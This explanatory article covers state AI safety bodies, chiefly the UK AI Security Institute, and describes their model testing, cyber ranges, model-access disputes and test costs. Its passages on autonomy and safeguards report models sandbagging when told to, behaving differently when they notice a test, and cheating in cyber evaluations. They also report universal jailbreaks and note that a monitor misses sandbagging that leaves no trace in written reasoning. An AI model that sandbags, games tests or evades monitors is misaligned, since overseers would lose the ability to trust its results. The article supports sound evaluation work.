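# In-house testing, research funding and standards-setting as core functions of state AI safety bodies

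## State AI safety bodies and their three functions

A state AI safety body is a publicly funded organisation tasked with understanding or reducing risks from artificial intelligence (AI), whatever its official name. The UK set up the first in 2023, and governments in North America, Asia and the rest of Europe followed within about two years. Most of these bodies are small technical units inside a ministry or agency, and most have no power to give companies orders. The UK and US bodies test AI models themselves, Canada's mainly funds outside researchers, and those in Singapore, Japan and South Korea work mostly on methods, standards and testing tools for others to use. So does the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement and standards agency, which also houses the US testing centre.

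### Frontier models and the wish for independent knowledge

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper from October 2023, names the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. A model that only matched those today would be far from the frontier.

Developers build such a model in two phases. During pre-training, the model processes millions or billions of text documents and learns to predict the next word. During fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on carefully chosen material so that it behaves as the developer and its users want. Most of the model's abilities come from pre-training, and nobody specifies them. More data and computing power improve average performance fairly predictably, but developers in 2023 could not tell in advance which skills a larger model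 would gain. After release, users often found abilities that the developer's tests had missed. Better wording of a question could sometimes improve a finished model's performance cheaply, as could a "scaffold", a program that lets the model plan, browse the web and act step by step.

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak argued for public spending on AI safety because the only people testing AI for safety were the companies developing it. He said these companies were competing to build the best models fastest, and the state should not leave them "marking their own homework". He also asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead of regulating straight away, he proposed building knowledge inside government.

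Sunak's claim about who was testing was a little too strong. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, note that a few non-profit groups had begun safety testing by early 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) made the claim more carefully in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK institute's founding paper. It said that a small number of private organisations evaluated the most advanced systems, that most of this work happened inside the large companies, and that outsiders could not verify the results. DSIT added that some tests touch on national security and require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

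Independence and secrecy are good reasons for a state to test AI systems itself. The risk of unexpected abilities is a weaker reason, because a government tester can miss a hidden ability just as a company can. DSIT conceded this in advance when it said the institute would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

### From a British taskforce to an international network

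The UK announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with an initial £100 million, and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced its successor, the AI Safety Institute, on 26 October. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, explained the change in a letter to a House of Lords committee chair, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023). She wrote it on 2 November, the second day of the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's launch notice, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute's first priority was to set up systems to test the powerful models due in 2024 before their developers launched them.

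Before the Bletchley summit, companies had briefed officials on the risks of their models. At the summit, the participating companies committed to independent testing (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*). The US announced an institute the same month, and Japan opened one in February 2024. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to link their institutes. The resulting International Network of AI Safety Institutes was formed in November 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but are not listed, and Kenya joined without having signed. Canada founded its institute in November 2024 and France followed in January 2025, according to the encyclopedia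 article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*.

The British and US institutes and the international network all dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. In February the British body became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change in Munich and, according to the Longterm Wiki, shifted the emphasis from bias and misinformation to cyberattacks, fraud and AI-enabled bioweapons. In June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still inside NIST, as NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as MLex reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The UK is its coordinator.

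The US centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name mainly reflected the federal government's adoption of "super intelligence" as its general term for AI, which Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

The UK institute and the US centre both kept testing models after they were renamed, so the new names should not be given too much weight. The UK renaming did mark a shift in which risks the institute studies. Before then, its work included experiments on whether chatbots give teenagers different career advice depending on their parents' occupations.

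### What each function produces

A government that wants to know whether a new model helps people carry out cyberattacks can test the model, pay researchers to study the problem, or develop and publish a procedure for such tests. The first produces a test result, the second produces research findings, and the third produces a standard.

**In-house testing produces findings about particular models.** The state body's own staff design and run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model or system can do or how it behaves. They first need model access, which can range from the public interface to a version with its safeguards removed, depending on what the developer allows. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) described a sequence that suits the cyberattack question. Staff start with a broad but shallow set of automated questions to see where the model appears strong. Specialists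 then turn to red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. A human uplift study measures how much further a person gets with the model than with existing tools such as web search. In an agent evaluation, the model is given tools and a goal and tries to carry out the steps itself.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Scale AI recently built one for chemistry, called DualChem, in partnership with the US centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that it contains 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends, and gives results for roughly 30 frontier models. The models were generally right about half the time, and the best about two-thirds. They also answered most questions even when they had recognised them as potentially dangerous.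 Scale withheld the questions because models learn widely distributed tests, and their scores then lose meaning.

The UK institute's first study of the cyberattack question, before the Bletchley summit, shows how hard the question is to answer clearly. The testing was only partly in-house, because the institute worked with the security firm Trail of Bits. The firm's experts broke an attack into tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or extracting data, and scored language models on each against expert performance. They concluded that the models available then might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. But the study had no comparison with people working without a model, so it could not measure uplift. In related work, the institute found that models could sometimes coach a user better than web search could, but were also wrong often enough to set a novice back.

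By 2026 the AI Security Institute could make much more precise statements. It compared the cyber capabilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, and found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A minister can use such a finding immediately, but it goes out of date when the next model is released.

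**Research funding produces knowledge and trained people outside government.** A body that works mainly through grants would probably not test the new model at all. It might pay a university group to study why test scores are a poor guide to what a real attacker can achieve, or to work on better safeguards. In 2023 DSIT named a problem of this kind, the "evaluation-capability gap", where evaluators underestimate what a system can do. The grant would produce papers, perhaps software, and some doctoral students trained in the subject who could later work for a company, a regulator or a testing institute. The minister would not get an answer about this model this month, but later questions may be easier to answer.

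**Work on methods and standards produces procedures that companies, universities and other governments can apply.** For the cyberattack question, a body with this function would publish instructions for a sound uplift study, with the comparison group that the 2023 exercise lacked. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to uplift studies, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SI stands for super intelligence). Someone still has to run the study to find out whether the model is dangerous.

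A standard is an agreed document that sets out terms, methods or requirements, so a guide from one agency is not yet a standard. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Specialised organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) normally write them, and they work slowly because they have to consult widely. Araujo and colleagues distinguish developing standards, which means identifying good practice and drafting guidelines, from setting them, which means turning guidelines into rules that are often enforceable. State AI safety bodies have mostly developed standards rather than set them.

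Published methods also allow private firms to test AI systems, which introduces three terms that are easy to confuse. Suppose a bank wants to give its programmers an AI agent but worries that the agent would write attack code on request. Assurance is evidence from testing or audit that helps the bank judge whether it can rely on the system. Accreditation is formal recognition that the testing firm is competent. Certification is a statement about the product, for instance that the agent meets a particular standard. The bank needs to know which of these a supplier is offering, because a certificate from a firm whose competence nobody has checked may be worth very little.

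### The IAPS typology and the meaning of "core"

The best-known attempt to classify these bodies is a report by Araujo and colleagues, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published in October 2024. They put the UK, US and Japanese institutes in a "first wave" of technical government bodies that had a specific mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no regulatory powers. The other bodies fitted this description less well or had published too little to judge.

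| Jurisdiction | Activities listed in 2024 | Place in the IAPS typology |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Evaluations, research, international coordination | First wave |
| US | Evaluations, developing and setting standards | First wave |
| Japan | Evaluations, developing standards | First wave |
| EU | Codes of practice, regulation, evaluations | Same period, but distinct |
| Singapore | Research | Potentially similar to the first wave |
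| Canada | Evaluations | Potentially similar to the first wave |
| France | Research and innovation, evaluations | Potentially a new trend |

The EU AI Office differs from the other bodies because it enforces the AI Act. The think tank CFG concluded in *The global AI safety institute network, explained* that the office is not an AI safety institute.

Araujo and colleagues named three core functions of the first wave of institutes: research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations contributing to all three. DSIT listed the UK institute's functions as evaluations, foundational research and information exchange, and *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) used the same list. These lists are reasonable descriptions of what the institutes set out to do, but they are less helpful for comparing what governments get for their money. "Research" in the IAPS sense covers both experiments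 by the institute's own staff, which build capacity inside the institute, and grants to a university, which build it there. Cooperation has no separate product, because joint work produces either findings, as in a joint test, or a method, as in a joint guide.

The typology also described the institutes at a single point in time, as Araujo and colleagues acknowledged. Only the UK had by then published substantial work on concrete evaluations. The US had detailed plans, and Japan had said that its institute would do no research and development of its own. For two of the first wave's three members, the claim that evaluations were central was therefore partly about intentions. Canada's entry is now the least accurate, because its institute went on to work mainly through outside researchers. In the same report, Araujo and colleagues expected the UK and US to work "upstream", creating tests, and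 Japan "downstream", adopting tests that others had created, and this has held up better.

They also recorded criticisms that the institutes specialise too narrowly, duplicate existing standards organisations, and are too close to the companies they examine. Duplication is mainly a problem for a body that writes methods, while closeness to industry matters most for one that needs developers' consent to test unreleased models.

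Most bodies combine functions. The UK institute tests models, but it also awards grants and has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guidelines and voluntary standards alongside agreements with developers and evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. A mandate that broad reveals little about priorities, so a body's core function is the one that takes most of its money and staff. Outsiders cannot always measure this directly. Araujo and colleagues listed the funding of the Japanese and French bodies as "unclear". Where accounts are missing, the next best evidence is what a body publishes.

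## The UK AI Security Institute: testing models inside government

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of DSIT, the UK's science ministry. Its staff evaluated more than 30 frontier models between November 2023 and the end of 2025. Until December 2025, the results went mainly to officials and AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute has published much more since then, including enough detail about one test for readers to follow it from the choice of risk to the public report.

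### One evaluation from start to finish

In April 2026 AISI tested how well Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from the US company Anthropic, could carry out cyberattacks. Staff had tracked this risk since 2023 and had already moved to harder kinds of test twice. They first questioned models in a chat window, then set capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Each challenge tests one skill, whereas a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across many machines and can take experts weeks. Because of these limits, the institute moved to cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks, as a member of staff explained in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*.

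The institute ran both kinds of test on Mythos Preview. Staff sort the capture-the-flag challenges into four levels of difficulty by the experience a person would need. The lowest suits someone technical without security training, such as a data analyst, and the highest requires at least ten years in the field. The range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and relies on vulnerabilities the builders planted.

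Staff run the model as an agent and limit the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that it can read and write. Mythos Preview had ten attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens for each. One attempt would not be enough, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

AISI scores each flag by whether the model retrieves it. On the range it counts completed steps, which separates models that would all score zero if only a full takeover counted. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It was still making progress when its budget ran out, so its average partly reflects where AISI set the limit. On expert-level flags Mythos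 Preview succeeded 73% of the time, and no model had managed any of those before April 2025. It failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates a site where computers control physical equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems there, so the failure is weak evidence about industrial systems.

AISI compares models with people mainly by how long tasks take human experts. Staff estimated that an expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones. For single tasks, they calculate a "time horizon", the length of task, in expert working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability, such as 50% or 80%. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, equivalent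 to a nearly sixfold increase in a year rather than a nearly threefold one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. AISI calls time horizons inexact predictors, because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and can easily complete others that people find hard.

The next step, reporting privately to the developer and the government, is the least visible to outsiders. The institute's leaders have close ties to government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI remained in contact with Anthropic after the first result and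 received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

AISI published its first Mythos results in the month the model was announced. It reported the scores, token budgets and numbers of attempts, and advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control access and keep comprehensive logs. It sensibly withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, but outsiders therefore cannot fully repeat the tests.

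### Inspect

AISI can test a new model quickly only if it does not have to write new software each time, so it uses Inspect, a framework for building and running evaluations. It released Inspect as open source in May 2024, as its *Fourth progress report* announced. An evaluation in Inspect has three separate parts: a set of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model works on them and with which tools, and a scorer. A tester can therefore run a new model on old tasks, or try a better scaffold, without rewriting the rest. AISI has also released Inspect Cyber, a version for agent-based cyber tests.

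METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, and the research group Epoch AI also run evaluations in Inspect. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) called Inspect "an international reference point for AI evaluations". A common framework makes it easier to share a test or check someone else's result, at least where the tasks are public.

### Biology, autonomy, safeguards and persuasion

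AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, pools two years of tests on models released between 2022 and October 2025. It does not name the models, and most scores are averages over ten attempts at each task. Many of its cyber figures are now out of date, but it remains the fullest account of the institute's testing in other areas.

In chemistry and biology, staff wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each and had people with doctorates or equivalent experience answer them. These experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models scored about 60% higher than the experts in biology, or roughly 61%. Other AI models mark some of the answers, and AISI says it is still working on how reliable such markers are. In a more telling experiment, staff asked people without scientific training to write a plan for a laboratory procedure. Those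 who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of those who had only the internet. Staff also had some of the model-written plans tried in a laboratory to check that the scoring matched what works in practice.

The autonomy tests measure how much a model can do without a person. In late 2023 the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time on software tasks that take a human at least an hour. By mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time. AISI also tests skills that a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, such as obtaining computing power. On 11 such tests the best score rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. The tests use simplified versions of each step, and models did worse on the later steps, so the scores do not show that a model could copy itself in the real world.

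Autonomy research also bears on whether any of the institute's scores can be trusted. A model might "sandbag", or deliberately do badly in a test to hide what it can do. AISI found that models can do this when told to. It then searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for signs of unprompted sandbagging and found none, though in a few cases models noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. The search relied on an automated monitor that read the models' outputs and written reasoning, so it would miss a model that sandbagged without writing down its intention.

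Staff test safeguards by posing as attackers and looking for "universal jailbreaks", methods that get a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. They have found one for every system they have tested. In tests on biological misuse, an expert needed about 10 minutes to find one for a leading model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Biological misuse is one of the areas that companies defend most heavily, and AISI found much weaker protection elsewhere. More capable models were not clearly harder to break. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack, so safety seems to depend on how much work a company puts into its defences.

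To study persuasion, researchers measured people's political attitudes before and after a conversation with a model. Larger models changed minds more, but training a model specifically to persuade had a bigger effect than making it larger. The same methods tended to make models less accurate. This study later appeared in the journal *Science*, according to AISI. A second project surveyed nearly 2,500 UK voters and found that 32% of chatbot users had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In experiments, people who used a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the web, and both groups believed less misinformation afterwards.

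### How far open-weight models trail

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw it or reliably keep its safeguards in place. The UK government therefore wants to know how long open models take to match the dangerous abilities of closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes how staff measured the gap of four to seven months in cyber abilities. They gave each model five attempts at 70 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then ran the models on The Last Ones. For each open model, they looked for the older closed model whose results it matched.

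| Open-weight model | Result on the 70 single tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with the best closed models released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

The lag of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older. That older model had not been at the cyber frontier, so V4-Pro's lag there was longer than seven months. AISI treats results from simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. The single-task results are also limited, because only 8 of the 70 tasks are at expert level.

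A bigger uncertainty is whether open models will repeat the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April as quickly. The open models had caught up with closed models from February 2026 and earlier, before that jump, and AISI warned that its result does not predict what will happen next. In July, AISI and the US centre, CAISI, also assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had been released but whose weights were still due to be published. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the most recent frontier models in cyber ability.

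### Zero Energy

AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart. It then built harder ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's public authority on cyber defence. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Experts spent five months on it (Faisal, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, 2026). The institute expected it to last "for a lot longer" than it did (quoted in Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

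On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had beaten one of its test ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the protected research systems in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model used as a control, failed every time. The models received a goal and no further help. They worked out theories about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took 15.4 hours or less, and the median cost was $168.

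*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists many caveats from the institute's technical report. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but nobody was monitoring it or responding to attacks. It was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. One of its standard Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and a router configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the designers had intended.

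The router mistake matters most because the network was supposed to have no easy way in. It weakens the claim that these models can break into a well-secured company, but it does not explain the difference between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. The comparison is therefore the stronger part of the finding, and it shows a very large change between two generations of one company's models. AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy.

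The NCSC turned the result into public advice. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), it warned that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

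### Staff, tools and early warning

A year before Zero Energy, the best models could often complete only the first stage of an AISI range. The institute could see how fast that changed because it had kept testing. It still uses 70 of its 96 single cyber tasks, partly to compare new models with old ones. A government that commissioned a separate study whenever a worrying model appeared would get results that are hard to compare. Early warning is probably the most valuable thing a permanent testing team provides, although maintaining it takes a lot of work. Zero Energy took months to build and did not last even one run against the first models to beat it.

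AISI needs people whom AI companies also want to hire. It had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff. Companies can pay leading researchers far more than the civil service can. AISI's website promotes a structure that lets staff "operate like a startup" inside government, substantial computing resources and priority access to top models, but does not mention pay. It names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford as places where senior staff used to work, and *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes a team drawn from around the world. In 2024 the institute also announced an office in San Francisco, close to several of the companies it competes with for staff. Few universities can match its early access to unreleased models, but that access depends on the companies continuing to grant it.

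AISI's testing is only partly in-house. SpecterOps, a US security firm, helped to build Zero Energy, and the firm's *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes the institute's thanks for "designing and building" the ranges used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks. AISI's own staff decide what to measure, run the models and interpret the results, which is where independence matters most. But if SpecterOps became unavailable, the institute would have to find or train people who can build realistic company networks.

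In its annual report, DSIT described AISI as the world's leading government capability for AI safety and security research. It cited the more than 30 models tested, the Trends Report, access agreements with the major developers, the growth in technical staff and the spread of Inspect. This is a good record for an organisation less than three years old, though the number of models covers its whole life, not just the reporting year. These are all products or resources, so Parliament can learn from them that the institute is busy and well regarded, but not whether anyone is safer. The department's only indicator for the outcome that includes AISI is the share of adults who report seeing potentially harmful content or behaviour online, which testing frontier models for cyber or biological risks could hardly affect.

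### From test scores to harm and to releases

Critics of this kind of testing argue that a model's score is little evidence of how much harm it will do in use. Harm also depends on who uses the model, what else they need to succeed, and whether anyone notices in time to stop them. A cyber range with no defenders and a set of biology questions both leave out much of this.

AISI accepts much of the criticism. Its Trends Report says that results in controlled settings may not carry over to the real world, where delays, costs and the difficulty of fitting a model into other systems all matter. After the Mythos test, AISI said it could not be sure the model could attack well-defended systems, partly because its test ranges did not penalise actions that would set off alarms. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026), which describes trials of frontier models in the government's own cyber defence,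 makes the same concession. Those trials should show how useful the models are to defenders, but they can reveal much less about what attackers would achieve.

The institute replies in part that it also studies people using models, as in the experiment with laboratory plans, and that it keeps making its ranges more realistic. It points out that tests can also understate what a model can do, because it often cannot fine-tune the models it tests and does not always build the best scaffold for them. Two weeks of work on one model's scaffold raised the model's cyber score by nearly 10 percentage points. A determined attacker with more time and money might get more out of a model than the institute did.

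This reply is stronger for some risks than for others. In an automated cyberattack, the model carries out most of the steps itself, so a realistic test range resembles a real attack fairly closely, except that it lacks defenders. A biological attack would also require materials, equipment and practical skill, and written questions don't test most of these. In the persuasion research, for example, models became better at changing people's minds in experiments, yet people who used them to look up political issues were no more misinformed than people who searched the web.

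It is harder to establish whether the findings change what companies release. The best evidence concerns safeguards, which AISI tests in partnership with the leading companies. The institute counts finding and fixing weaknesses as a key part of this work. Some models have become much harder to break, but AISI attributes this to defences that the companies added, such as live monitoring of conversations. The Trends Report does not name the models, so readers cannot link a particular repair to a particular test. The two models that took 10 minutes and seven hours to break may have come from different companies.

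There is less evidence that an AISI test delayed or restricted a release. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because it considered the model too powerful, and AISI's account of its tests does not mention any changes the company made in response. In August 2026, OpenAI expanded its safeguard testing before releasing Astra, after its own preliminary evaluations could not rule out the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. GPT-6.2 Astra was already in public use when AISI published the Zero Energy results that December. Publishing them could still warn organisations that might be attacked, but AISI could only have influenced the launch earlier and in private.

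## Model access and computing power: the UK institute in autumn 2026

AISI can influence a model's launch only if it has the model beforehand, in a version that allows the tests it needs to run, and can pay for enough computing power to get reliable results. In September 2026 it did not get early access to some of the leading American models because the White House wanted US agencies to examine them first.

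### The access dispute

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI for testing. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Anthropic announced that only "a set of US organisations" could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. AISI did test another American model that week, Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September.

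According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released for general use on the same day. Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. AISI could therefore query Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but it could not see how the model would behave with fewer safeguards in those two fields, which are central to the institute's work. Anthropic did cite outside testing by METR in support of its own risk assessment.

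Politico revealed on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, and that a British official confirmed the report the next day. An unnamed US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official also gave another reason: "Because they're American companies". Henry de Zoete, AISI's director by then, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model.

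Two days before the Politico report, the companies had also launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get these models for testing either. The institute could presumably still use the public versions, but it had lost the chance to test them early and with special access.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position and that AISI would again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (summarised in Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The White House and the two American companies did not immediately answer Reuters' questions (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*). The next day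 Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", in the words of the Cabinet Office's announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which did not name the models.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. This matches the time between the two newspaper reports, 24 September to 11 October, but AISI had gone without Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, or about 40 days. The date of the request is uncertain. Butcher writes that it prompted Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1, so it must have reached the company by the start of September. The accounts also differ on how forceful the request was. Politico wrote that the White House "asked" the companies, while Butcher writes that it "ordered" them.

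It is also unclear whether AISI had access to November's frontier models before their public release. The October reversal allowed early testing but did not guarantee it. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) covered the Zero Energy results on 2 December. Those results came after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, but AISI may have begun testing the model weeks earlier.

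### Why a request was enough

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and the leading developers have always given it access voluntarily. Anthropic therefore broke no British rule by withholding Mythos 5.1.

The US government had much more influence over the company. In June the government had temporarily restricted exports of two earlier Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Jones reports that the Commerce Department had worried that users could get around the models' safeguards. After that experience, the company would probably take a White House request seriously, whether or not it was an order. Refusing AISI also had few drawbacks for the developers, because they have testing agreements with the US centre and could still point to a government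 test.

AISI therefore needs consent from both the developer and the developer's government. Goodwill between Britain and a company secures only the company's consent. Even Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, belongs to an American company. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described a fear in the UK that reviewing frontier AI would be left to the US government alone. For about six weeks, this was nearly true of Anthropic's most capable model, though not of OpenAI's.

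### Levels of access

A developer can give a tester access by letting them type questions into the public product, by handing over the complete model, or through several useful arrangements in between.

| Level of access | Question a tester can answer | What the tester still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What can an ordinary user get from the model, and how hard are its safeguards to break? | What the model could do if the safeguards failed |
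| Reduced safeguards | How much would the model help with an attack or a weapon if it did not refuse? | How the model arrived at its answers |
| Visible reasoning | Did the model notice the test, cheat, or hold back? | Anything that leaves no trace in the written reasoning |
| Fine-tuning | What could someone get from the model by training it further, and would its safeguards survive? | The calculations inside the model |
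| Weights | What happens inside the model, and how does it behave on the tester's own computers? | How the developer's live monitoring would respond |

Access to a version with reduced safeguards, beyond the public interface, matters most for AISI's cyber and biology tests, because a model that refuses to write attack code scores the same as one that cannot. A tester with only the public version can try to break the safeguards first, but the score then partly measures the tester's skill at breaking them. Fable 5.1 was therefore a poor substitute for Mythos 5.1.

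Visible reasoning is the written working that many models produce before they answer. Developers often hide it from customers or show only a summary. Testers need it to judge whether a result means what it appears to mean. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A pass may therefore show only that the model found a shortcut, and its visible reasoning is the best place to check for one.

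Fine-tuning lets testers imitate a well-equipped attacker who has a stolen or openly published model. AISI studied a related problem in open protein models, whose developers can remove dangerous material from the training data. In October it found that this safeguard worked well but might fail after fine-tuning. Testers could not have learned this by only asking the finished model questions, and AISI often lacks the access it needs to fine-tune closed models.

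Weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. A tester who has them can study the model's internal activity and run secret tasks without sending them through the developer's computers. Developers have good reason to refuse to share the weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that the companies themselves could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. A government laboratory holding the weights of several companies' models would be an additional and very attractive target for thieves.

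More access is not always better. Much of a commercial model's protection comes from separate programs that monitor conversations and block some of them. To test those programs, AISI needs the product as customers use it, and the weights alone would not help.

### The cost of a test

Once AISI has a model, it has to pay for running it. Developers charge by the token, so a simple formula gives the approximate cost of an evaluation:

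**cost = tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token**

Suppose a tester sets 50 tasks, gives the model ten attempts at each, and allows 20 million tokens per attempt. That comes to 10 billion tokens, which would cost $50,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million. Actual bills differ from this estimate because developers usually charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads, and an agent that finishes early does not use its whole allowance.

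GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy cost a median of $168 each, which puts all 12 at roughly $2,000. At this current price, the 500 attempts in the example would cost $84,000 instead of $50,000. A government can easily afford this for one model, but the cost rises when staff test several models, repeat the tests with better scaffolds, or allow more tokens.

The token allowance is the hardest number to choose. With the other assumptions unchanged, it has the following effect on the cost of the 500 attempts:

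| Tokens per attempt | Total tokens | Cost at $5 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 1.25 billion | $6,250 |
| 20 million | 10 billion | $50,000 |
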